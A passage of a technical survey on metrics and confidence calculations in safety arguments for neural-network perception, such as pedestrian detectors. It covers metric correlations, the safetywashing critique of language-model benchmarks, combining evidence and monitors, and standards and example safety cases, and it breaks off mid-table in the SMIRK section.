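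The recipe's gain in adversarial robustness is also doubtful. Under the stronger AutoAttack, its score rises only from 0.03 to 0.05, while adversarial training raises the score from 0.04 to 0.68. The 0.68 is higher than the score under the weaker attacks, which suggests that the AutoAttack test used a smaller limit on the changes. An engineer who relied on the weaker attacks could have given up most of the network's corruption robustness for almost no gain in adversarial robustness.

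### Most scores rise together

Such conflicts are the exception in this study. The last column of the table covers networks trained first on unlabeled images and then fully on ImageNet. Seven of their eight scores are better, although the changes in corruption robustness and calibration could be due to chance, and tests with AutoAttack show no gain in adversarial robustness.

The researchers also calculated rank correlations across all 326 networks. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores rank the networks in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and near 0 if the scores are unrelated. More accurate networks tend to have better class balance, object focus, shape bias, out-of-domain robustness and even adversarial robustness. Accuracy correlates especially strongly with class balance. Object focus correlates strongly with every dimension except calibration. Hesse and colleagues conclude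 that there are few trade-offs and that a network can do well on many dimensions at once.

This is compatible with the fact that adversarial training lowers accuracy, because adversarial training changes only the training method. The correlations come from comparing networks that differ in many ways, and a better design or more training data can raise accuracy and robustness together.

Calibration is the main exception. The paper lists only out-of-domain robustness, class balance and shape bias as significantly correlated with it, although another passage also includes accuracy. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration separately, and they can also correct it on its own. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with artificially foggy street scenes. Recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

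Correlations also depend on which networks researchers include. Adversarial and corruption robustness were not significantly correlated across the 326 networks, but their correlation was 0.65 in a smaller group chosen to resemble the networks in an earlier study. The correlation was negative for convolutional networks, the older design for images, and positive for transformers, a newer one, so the overall figure would be misleading for an engineer working with either design.

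### Results for object detectors

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a similar study of 61 object detectors. It scores each detector by its lowest mean average precision (mAP) under any type of corruption or attack. Detectors with a higher mAP on ordinary images also did better under corruption, but mAP on ordinary images was a poor predictor of performance under attack. Robustness to corruption was unrelated to robustness to attacks.

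The evidence for that last result is weak because all the detectors had very low worst-case scores under corruption, mostly because of artificial motion blur and fog. The paper acknowledges that scores this low hardly support any conclusions, though it reports the same findings for average scores. It also found strong correlations between the common variants of mAP, so reporting several of them adds little evidence.

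Metrics designed for safety can add information that standard metrics don't provide. Volk and colleagues give four results for 3D detection and tracking. The result with the highest safety score, 0.58, has an mAP of only 0.22, while the one with the highest mAP, 0.37, has a safety score of 0.47. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) compared the usual metrics for detecting unfamiliar objects, AUROC and FPR95, with newer ones. The significant correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, and one new metric was unrelated to the usual ones.

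### Safetywashing

The overlap between metrics became controversial in language model research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on its results on 12 ability benchmarks. These scores captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher means safer.

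| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
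| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

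They found the same problem in image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, correlated with ordinary accuracy at 97.9%. Accuracy under a gradient attack correlated with it at −41.8%, whereas Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation. The results probably differ because the earlier study used only adversarially trained networks for this comparison.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property. The correlation with accuracy was 98.5% for the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, but only 15.2% for a measure closely related to expected calibration error. If a network's answers at confidence c are right with probability p, the Brier score for right and wrong answers has two parts:

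Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A network that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a much worse score because it is less accurate.

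Citing a Brier score alongside accuracy therefore adds little evidence to a safety argument. Metrics that correlate with accuracy can still be useful. If a generally better detector misses fewer pedestrians in fog, the road is safer, whatever caused the improvement. The safetywashing criticism applies to claims of special progress on safety, whereas a safety argument has to establish that a particular network is good enough.

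### Later studies of language models

Later work supports the warning but also finds that safety benchmarks often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models differently. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than the concept was. Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts.

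The study also found a clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with models that were better at the first tending to be worse at the second. A pedestrian detector has a similar trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms. In both cases, a single metric would hide the trade-off.

Other apparent trade-offs come from small samples. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, correctly recognizing harmless behaviour correlated at −0.64 with avoiding harmful tasks, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

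In one of these benchmarks, models label recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe and are scored by F1. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Safety and capability can also be nearly unrelated. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the safetywashing data and found that many of the benchmarks that do not correlate with capability also correlate little with one another, except for three jailbreak tests.

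### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation between two metrics does not make either one unnecessary for a particular network. Among the 61 detectors, those with a higher ordinary mAP did better under corruption, but all had very low worst-case scores. A manufacturer that chose the most accurate detector would get one of the better ones in fog, but it might still be far too poor to use.

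Correlations across networks also do not show which inputs each network fails on. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians and each misses 50. If they miss the same 50, using both detectors finds no more people than using one, but if they miss entirely different people, the pair finds everyone. Each detector's miss rate is 5% in both cases. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore proposes metrics that compare several detectors object by object.

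Agreement alone is not enough either. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) tests whether detectors that search for objects described in words give the same result when the wording changes. It cautions that two wordings may agree because both miss the object, so engineers must also check the detection rate.

### One combined score or separate thresholds

To rank networks across all nine dimensions, Hesse and colleagues propose the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy):

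QUBA = Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, divided by Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the network's score on dimension i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation for that dimension, calculated without the top and bottom 10% of networks. Calibration error and size count negatively. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other dimensions have 1 each, so the weights total 6. A QUBA score of 1 means the network is, on average, one standard deviation better than the typical network.

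Because the score is an average, strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. A network that is three standard deviations worse than average in calibration and one standard deviation better in each of the other five dimensions scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33, so it ranks above a network that is average in all six.

This happens near the top of the real ranking. Hiera-B-Plus is second with 1.03, ahead of ConvNeXtV2-B with 0.96, but ConvNeXtV2-B is better on accuracy, object focus, calibration and all three kinds of robustness. Hiera-B-Plus ranks higher because of its class balance, shape bias and smaller size, although its calibration error is more than five times as large (0.0130 against 0.0023). If a safety argument set a maximum calibration error of 0.01, Hiera-B-Plus would fail regardless of its class balance.

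Users can change the weights, but if they give a poor score more weight, better scores elsewhere can still offset it. Some composite scores limit this compensation by emphasizing the worst component. The combined object and lane score from Gamerdinger and colleagues does this, although a good lane score can still offset a poor object score. They caution that their metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

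The QUBA ranking changes little when the researchers estimate the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 networks (the average rank correlation is 0.97), but it changes much more when they change one of the tests. When they measure adversarial robustness with AutoAttack, most networks score close to 0, and the standard deviation falls from 0.11 to 0.03. A network that scores 0.72 is then about 23 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 1.3 points to its QUBA score at a weight of 1/3. Adversarially trained networks take the top five places, with accuracies of 73% to 77%, compared with 85% to 88% for the original top five.

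QUBA also compares networks with one another instead of with a safety requirement. If every network did badly in fog, the least bad one would still score well in fog. The score suits its purpose of helping people choose a network. In a safety argument, engineers could first reject every network that misses a minimum threshold, then use a weighted score to choose among the rest.

Whether a network meets a threshold still depends on the test used. If the minimum adversarial robustness were 0.4, the average network from the long training recipe would pass under the two simpler attacks but fail under AutoAttack.

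## Combining metrics and safety measures in one argument

When a safety argument sets a separate threshold for each metric, engineers still have to work out how much confidence the results give together. The calculation depends on why there are several metrics. If the top claim splits into sub-claims that must all be true, such as good detection in rain and good detection at night, each extra sub-claim lowers confidence in the whole. The metrics may instead come from different kinds of evidence for the same claim, such as road recordings and simulations, or describe separate safeguards that each remove part of the risk, such as a monitor and a second sensor. Extra evidence and extra safeguards usually help, but much less if they can fail for the same reason.

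Here, confidence means a person's degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a probability. It is not the score that a network assigns to a bounding box.

### Sub-claims that must all be true

Suppose the top claim requires five sub-claims: the detector finds nearby pedestrians, copes with bad weather, has representative training data, gives well-calibrated scores and runs fast enough. Engineers are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If nobody knows how the sub-claims depend on one another, engineers can only add the five 5% doubts to get 25%, which guarantees a confidence of at least 75%.

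The number of sub-claims matters much more here than their independence. With 20 sub-claims at 95% confidence each, confidence in the top claim is 36% if the sub-claims are independent, and the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is zero. To guarantee 95% confidence in a top claim with five sub-claims, engineers would need 99% confidence in each.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both always give very low confidence near the top of a large argument, almost regardless of what it contains. They instead choose a rule based on how the sub-claims relate. For example, if each sub-claim covers a different hazard, they average the confidences, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% and shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 90.5%.

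The 90.5% average is too high for a claim that the system handles every hazard. That claim requires all three sub-claims to be true, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three. The average is better understood as the expected share of the risk that true sub-claims cover.

Multiplying confidence figures is correct when each figure already takes the earlier steps into account. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The company must detect the attack (48% confidence), then update its safety case (81%), then shut the function down (56%). Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence in the claim.

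### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

A multi-legged argument supports one claim in two separate ways. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used one for its protection software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much confidence a second leg adds.

Each leg of the argument consists of evidence and the assumptions that make it relevant. For example, 4,603 tests without a failure show with 99% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one of 1,000 uses, provided that the tests represent real use. If engineers have a 1% doubt that they do, their total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind reduce only the statistical part of this doubt. A second leg can reduce the rest, because it may still be valid if the first leg's assumptions are false.

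Let a be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumptions are true, p the probability that they are false, and r the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. Then the doubt is at most

- a(1 − p) + p with one leg
- a(1 − r) + r with two legs

These formulas are cautious because they assume the claim is false if no leg has true assumptions, and they add no extra confidence when both legs are valid. With a and p both at 0.1, one leg gives 81% confidence. The table shows the effect of adding a second leg of the same strength.

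| Probability that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (the value if they are independent) | 89.1% |
| 0 (they are never false together) | 90% |

If the claim were certain whenever both legs were valid, independent assumptions would give 97.2% confidence, but Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. A leg based on logical proof can add more. If the proof makes the claim certain whenever its assumptions are true, combining it with the test leg gives 98.1% confidence, compared with 90% for the proof alone. A robustness proof for a pedestrian detector would not have this effect, because it covers only small changes to test images.

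The second leg adds nothing if its assumptions fail together with the first leg's. Suppose a team tests a detector on road recordings and in simulation, but takes the conditions for both from the same list. If the list omits electric scooters, both tests omit them, and their agreement is no evidence about scooters. Bloomfield and Littlewood also doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent, because finding one false suggests that the engineers misunderstand the system in general, which makes the others less credible. They cite a study showing that more than a century of separate measurements did not prevent physicists from being overconfident about the values of physical constants.

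*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models two legs for conventional software in more detail. One leg tests the program, and can go wrong if the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test passed, is faulty. The other verifies the program against its specification, and can go wrong if the specification is faulty. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. However, the probability that the oracle and specification are both faulty in this example is 10%, lower than the 17.5% it would be if the faults were independent.

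In another example, the two faults tend to occur together. Each has a probability of 20%, and the probability of both is 10% instead of the 4% it would be if they were independent. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding verification reduces it only to 0.062. If the faults are even more closely linked, successful verification can slightly lower the confidence gained from testing.

Even in an argument with a single leg, favorable evidence can lower confidence in the claim. In an extreme case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered it from 99.6% to 66.8%. The assumed beliefs implied that the software would fail about seven times in that many tests, so a perfect record raised the probability of a faulty test oracle from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright found these numbers with a search program and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The reasoning is still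 relevant to neural networks. If a detector finds every one of thousands of difficult pedestrians, engineers should check whether the test images were also in the training set.

### Safeguards that each remove part of the risk

Suppose a camera network misses a pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters. A monitor catches 90% of these misses, and the car then slows down safely. A second sensor fails to detect the pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters. Multiplying the three rates gives

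0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

which is one undetected pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. This result assumes that the second sensor works equally well when the other two have failed. Without that assumption, the formula is

P(all fail) = P(miss) × P(no alarm, given a miss) × P(second sensor fails, given a miss and no alarm)

Fog is a common cause because it can affect all three factors. If it makes the second sensor fail in half of the uncaught misses, the probability of not detecting a pedestrian rises fiftyfold to 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000 encounters.

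Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this. Suppose 1% of encounters are in fog and all the uncaught misses happen there. If the second sensor fails in half of the foggy encounters and in 1 in 200 of the other encounters, its overall failure rate is still about 1 in 100. The overall results for the camera and the monitor would also be unchanged.

Engineers therefore have to test the second sensor on uncaught misses, the cases that the other safeguards missed. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor fails in at most 1% of these cases, they need it to work in about 300 of them without a failure. Uncaught misses occur once in 1,000 encounters, so this takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the whole system directly for a rate of 10⁻⁵. Testing the parts separately takes far fewer encounters only because it assumes that their failures are independent.

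The engineers can save some effort by collecting foggy encounters on purpose and then weighting the results by how often fog occurs. They can also choose safeguards that share fewer causes of failure. A laser scanner does not need daylight, so darkness is less likely to disable both it and a camera, but thick fog may affect both. Two camera networks trained on the same images share more causes of failure than a camera and a laser scanner do.

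### Counting monitors towards a target

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to include monitors in a numerical target. In their example, a network looks for stop signs on German roads. It may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the engineers must show this with 99.99% confidence. If testing is the only evidence, the network may miss at most 148 signs in 100,000 test images. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of 100,000, because the test must allow for chance.

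The calculation then takes account of other facts. The car may be used outside its operating domain, for instance after crossing into France, and the engineers put the probability of this at 0.05%. Since nobody can test every possible situation outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. A monitor then recovers some of the lost margin. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 missed signs, or 42.5%, but the calculation counts only 30% because the sample is small. Apart from a negligible term, the formula is

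P(unsafe) ≤ m(1 − o)(1 − c) + o(1 − d)

Here m is the upper bound that testing gives for the miss rate, o is the probability of use outside the domain, c is the share of misses that the monitor catches, and d is the share of use outside the domain that the car detects. The table shows the largest m that meets the target, first with perfect labels and then with wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images.

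| Facts included | Largest m, perfect labels | Largest m, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also the monitor for missed signs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a GPS check that the car is in Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The label errors weaken the safety argument more than the GPS check strengthens it. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a dangerous miss, so the calculation adds the full 0.1% to the measured miss rate. If the argument uses test results alone, this lowers the permitted number of missed signs from 148 to 63.

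The method handles dependence between the network and the monitor correctly within the operating domain, because it measures the monitor on the signs that the network missed. But its stated confidence is slightly too high. The bounds on the miss rate and the monitor each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 99.98%. The estimate of use outside the domain relies partly on expert judgement, which adds doubt that is harder to quantify.

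Kläs and colleagues recommend installing most detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence but not counting them in this calculation. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but they have no representative sample of inputs from outside the operating domain. The GPS check can be counted because engineers can estimate how often cars leave Germany and how reliably GPS detects it.

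### The box-enlargement proof

All these calculations assume that the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. Cheng and colleagues tested this assumption on their proposal to enlarge every predicted box to cover the whole pedestrian.

For each training image, their method measures how much each box must grow to cover the labelled box. It then takes the largest factors it has found, which in the example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, and enlarges every later box by those factors. The first version of the safety argument had one goal and two pieces of evidence:

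- *Goal:* in the operating domain, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.
- *Evidence 1:* the training data faithfully represent the operating domain.
- *Evidence 2:* on the training data, the enlarged box always covers the label.

When the researchers translated the argument into logical formulas, they found that the goal does not follow, because it is about pedestrians and Evidence 2 is about labels. If a label leaves out an outstretched arm, a box can cover the label without covering the person. The researchers had to add a claim that every label in the training data contains the whole pedestrian. They also had to add the logical rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

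With these additions, a computer-checked proof succeeds in two steps. First, on the training data, the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian, so the box covers the pedestrian. Second, Evidence 1 extends this result to the whole operating domain.

The missing claim can also make the calculated confidence too high. If engineers were 100% confident in both original pieces of evidence, a standard rule for combining evidence could give 100% confidence in the goal, even though poor labels could still make the goal false. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combined confidence is only an upper bound until someone has shown that the sub-claims logically imply the goal.

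The proof supports its conclusion only if its premises are true. The researchers took Evidence 1 to mean that any behaviour that holds for all the training images also holds everywhere in the domain. This is an extremely strong assumption, and a single new pedestrian whose box has to grow by a factor of 2.0 would disprove it. When the network misses a pedestrian completely, the method has no box to enlarge, so a safety argument needs separate evidence about such misses. The proof is still useful because it shows reviewers exactly which statements they have to check.

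### Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

Dempster's rule, which Cheng and colleagues criticize, comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets engineers leave part of their belief uncommitted. For example, a road test might justify a belief of 0.8 in a claim and leave 0.2 uncommitted, while a simulation justifies 0.7 and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The rule treats the two sources as independent and multiplies the uncommitted parts to get 0.06, so the combined belief is 0.94.

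Dempster's rule can give odd results when the sources conflict. If the simulation instead gave 0.7 against the claim, the product of the opposing beliefs would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rule discards this conflicting part and rescales the rest, which gives 0.55 for the claim, 0.32 against it and 0.14 uncommitted. The uncommitted part is smaller than in either source, even though the sources contradict each other. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules but have not agreed on one.

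Subjective logic also divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but it can calculate these from the amount of data. With s successes and f failures, the usual formulas are

belief = s/(s + f + 2), disbelief = f/(s + f + 2), uncertainty = 2/(s + f + 2)

*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a blog post from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, uses work by Benjamin Herd and Simon Burton to apply the method to a network that recognizes construction signs. The network finds 470 of 480 signs, so its measured recall is 98%. The uncertainty is 2/482, or 0.4%. The opinion corresponds to a 95% range of plausible recall values, with a lower end of about 96%. The institute lowers this cautious estimate to about 95% after including a measure of calibration.

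The reduction to 96% is justified because 480 signs are a limited sample. The further reduction to 95% is harder to justify. The network found 470 signs regardless of its confidence scores, so poor calibration would not make that count wrong. Wrong labels could, as could a test set that does not represent the road. Subjective logic can include those doubts too, but engineers have to decide how each one affects the recall before combining them.

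Bloomfield and Rushby object to using either method for a whole safety argument because such methods combine several judgments: whether the argument is logically sound, whether there is evidence against it, and how strong it is. They prefer to settle the first two before calculating confidence. Following this order would have exposed the missing claim about labels. Subjective logic is still a reasonable way to describe the uncertainty in a single measurement, as in the construction-sign example.

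### Thresholds that nobody can justify

A safety argument with many metrics seems to need many acceptance thresholds, and for most metrics nobody knows the right value. According to Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, engineers must justify a threshold by showing that meeting it on the test data implies an acceptable failure rate in use. This requires evidence that the test data can expose the relevant faults and represents the operating domain, that the metric correlates with real performance, and that the results extend to untested inputs. An argument that relies on several metrics holds only if the network meets every threshold.

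Partly hidden pedestrians show why a safety argument needs more than one metric. Researchers searched a trained detector for internal outputs that respond to the lower half of the body. Ten of these responded to at least 80% of unmasked pedestrians, but to only 5% to 25% of pedestrians whose lower half the researchers had masked. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this reliance on legs, so a threshold on that count alone is weak support for a claim about detecting people behind parked cars.

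Kläs and colleagues divide the safety argument into two branches, so only some metrics need a fixed threshold. The first branch shows that the rate of dangerous errors meets a numerical target, which engineers can derive from the vehicle's permitted failure rate. The second shows that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that further improvement would cost far more than it is worth. A metric such as scenario coverage can support the second branch without a universal threshold, because engineers keep filling gaps in the data until new images no longer bring a worthwhile improvement.

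This removes many arbitrary thresholds, but engineers still have to judge what is worthwhile. A developer with a small budget may also stop early and call the result reasonable. The numerical target guards against this, because a network that misses it is not safe enough, however hard the developer has tried.

### Weaknesses missing from the list

An argument that deals with every known weakness may still omit an unknown one, and this possibility can greatly reduce confidence in safety. If engineers are 95% confident that they have dealt with all the listed weaknesses, but only 80% confident that the list is complete, multiplying the two gives 76% confidence overall. Some published methods for calculating confidence barely account for an incomplete list. In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, confidence that a hazard list was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated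 confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Tests on representative data provide some protection against weaknesses that nobody has named, because the resulting errors still raise the detector's overall miss rate. This works only for weaknesses that cause errors often enough. One that causes a failure in 1 of 100,000 encounters has only a 14% chance of appearing in a test of 15,000. The worst-case allowance for use outside the operating domain covers some of the remaining risk, but engineers have to estimate how often such use occurs.

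People can also search for omissions directly. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess an argument by its logic, its probability, its residual risks and its ability to withstand challenge. To challenge an argument, critics look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. One defeater for the box-enlargement argument would be that the labels may be too small. The engineers must answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. They must also consider the remaining risks together, because many minor doubts may add up to an unacceptable risk.

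This gives reviewers a record of which omissions the team considered and why it accepted or rejected each one, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. If the team finds new weaknesses after release, it can use the record to see which claims they affect.

### Confidence and false precision

A confidence figure of 77% can look like a measurement even if it comes from five guesses. In a review for NASA, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that all twelve methods they examined for calculating confidence could produce implausible results. An average, for example, can hide a serious gap, since nineteen sub-claims at 95% and one at 5% average 90.5%. An average can also change when someone only rearranges the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if an engineer splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%.

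Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject an argument containing a sub-claim with 5% confidence before calculating anything. They also consider the splitting example contrived, because each part would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on engineers lowering their confidence after a split, which the formula does not require.

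Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can also mislead. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are sufficiently independent, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the analysis supported the claim. The test result is still valid if the two are not independent, so the total should not fall below 95%.

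The case for using numbers anyway is that a risk estimate is incomplete without them. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper assessment of risk requires a numerical level of confidence in each claim. A simple formula shows why:

risk = P(argument is right) × risk if right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose engineers are 99% confident in the rate of 10⁻⁵ from the three safeguards, and the rate would be 10⁻² if their argument were wrong. The expected rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the claimed rate. About 91% of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong, so improving the detector would help less than checking the argument.

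Verbal descriptions of risk can cause problems, and so can numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Officials involved in the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on calculated risks although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

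Numbers are most useful for finding the weak part of an argument. In a hypothetical software example, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that a faulty program would pass its tests 33% of the time, mainly because the test oracle was poor. Requiring a specification that is easy to test reduced this to 13%. The exact percentages mean little, but comparing them shows where more work would help. For the same reason, engineers can report the chain of safeguards as a range, from 10⁻⁵ if the second sensor fails independently to 10⁻³ if it fails whenever the other two do, and then measure how that sensor performs in fog.

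## Complete safety arguments: vehicles, trains, aircraft and language models

A complete safety argument needs acceptance thresholds, and no current standard sets them for neural networks. Published arguments for a pedestrian detector, an emergency brake, a driverless train and a car that takes instructions in ordinary language differ in how they handle the missing thresholds. All four come from research projects, not applications for approval. Developers of large language models face a harder version of this problem because they often have to show that a model cannot do something.

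### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 road-vehicle standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a neural network missing a pedestrian in a foggy camera image. Developers search for dangerous scenarios, reduce the risk in the known ones and estimate how likely the unknown ones are. They must also set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, but the standard does not prescribe its value.

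ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a life cycle for AI in road vehicles, in which each phase produces evidence for the safety argument. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) points out that the document does not specify the AI safety requirements a system must meet. Requiring a 95% detection rate for stop signs, as in Hawkins's example, is one way to apply it, and another manufacturer could justify a different rate.

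UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the car fails to detect at most one nearby pedestrian in 1,000, and field data show two in 1,000, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt. The developer chooses the metric and the threshold.

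Engineers using AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues, work through six stages, from setting the scope of the argument to installing the network, and produce 34 documents and other items of evidence. The numbers AMLAS gives are examples. In its aviation guidance, EASA asks applicants to bound how far a network's performance may fall on new data and to measure performance on separate test data. Aviation's fixed failure limits apply to aircraft functions, so the applicant has to work out what share of a function's limit applies to the network, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft.

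*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviewed other aviation and rail documents, which were less advanced at the time. ED-324, a planned process standard for AI in aircraft, had missed its 2024 publication date. The European rail software standard mentioned AI but gave no guidance on approving it.

Leaving the values open makes sense because a miss rate that is tolerable when an attentive driver can still brake may be far too high for a driverless car. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, likewise assumes no universal thresholds and ties every claim to one configuration, task and environment. But a developer can then choose a threshold after seeing the results, so a reviewer needs to know where each threshold came from and when the developer set it.

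### KI Absicherung: a method for pedestrian detection

KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") was a German project led by Volkswagen that ran from 2019 to 2022, with 24 partners and a budget of €41 million. It worked on networks that detect pedestrians in camera images, partly using synthetic street scenes. In the planned system, a plausibility check and a monitor examine the network's output. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) describes the approach as risk-based, with a safety argument built from evidence.

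The partners took their list of weaknesses largely from Willers and colleagues and from Sämann and colleagues, then matched metrics and safety measures to each one. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, gives the example of brittleness:

1. The requirement is that the detector still works under reasonable disturbances. Engineers derive these from the operating domain, the data and the camera's specifications.
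2. The metric is performance on corrupted images.
3. One safety measure is AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each image.
4. The evidence is the improvement in the metric, measured on 14 kinds of corruption that the training did not include.

The partners developed and evaluated about 80 such mechanisms. For each one, its developer worked with a safety engineer and a tester to produce a metric, a test strategy and a small piece of the safety argument.

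This procedure can show that a safety measure works, but not that the result is good enough. If AugMix reduced the miss rate on corrupted images from 40% to 25%, for example, the detector would still be dangerous. Project members later published an illustrative criterion that requires the network to make a correct detection with confidence above a set level, such as 70%, on 95% of inputs. The remaining errors must be spread evenly over all scenarios, to guard against a network that fails mainly in fog. The 95% still has to come from an analysis of which errors the other sensors and the monitor can catch.

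According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project produced an industry consensus on the method, and the partners planned to bring its results into ISO/PAS 8800. The question of how much remaining risk society should accept was still open.

### SMIRK: a complete case for one simple road

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its developers published the software with the full safety case, so outsiders can check every number. They deliberately limited the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

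When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the area around the detection with the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results on 208,884 synthetic images kept apart for verification:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
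|---|---|---|---|
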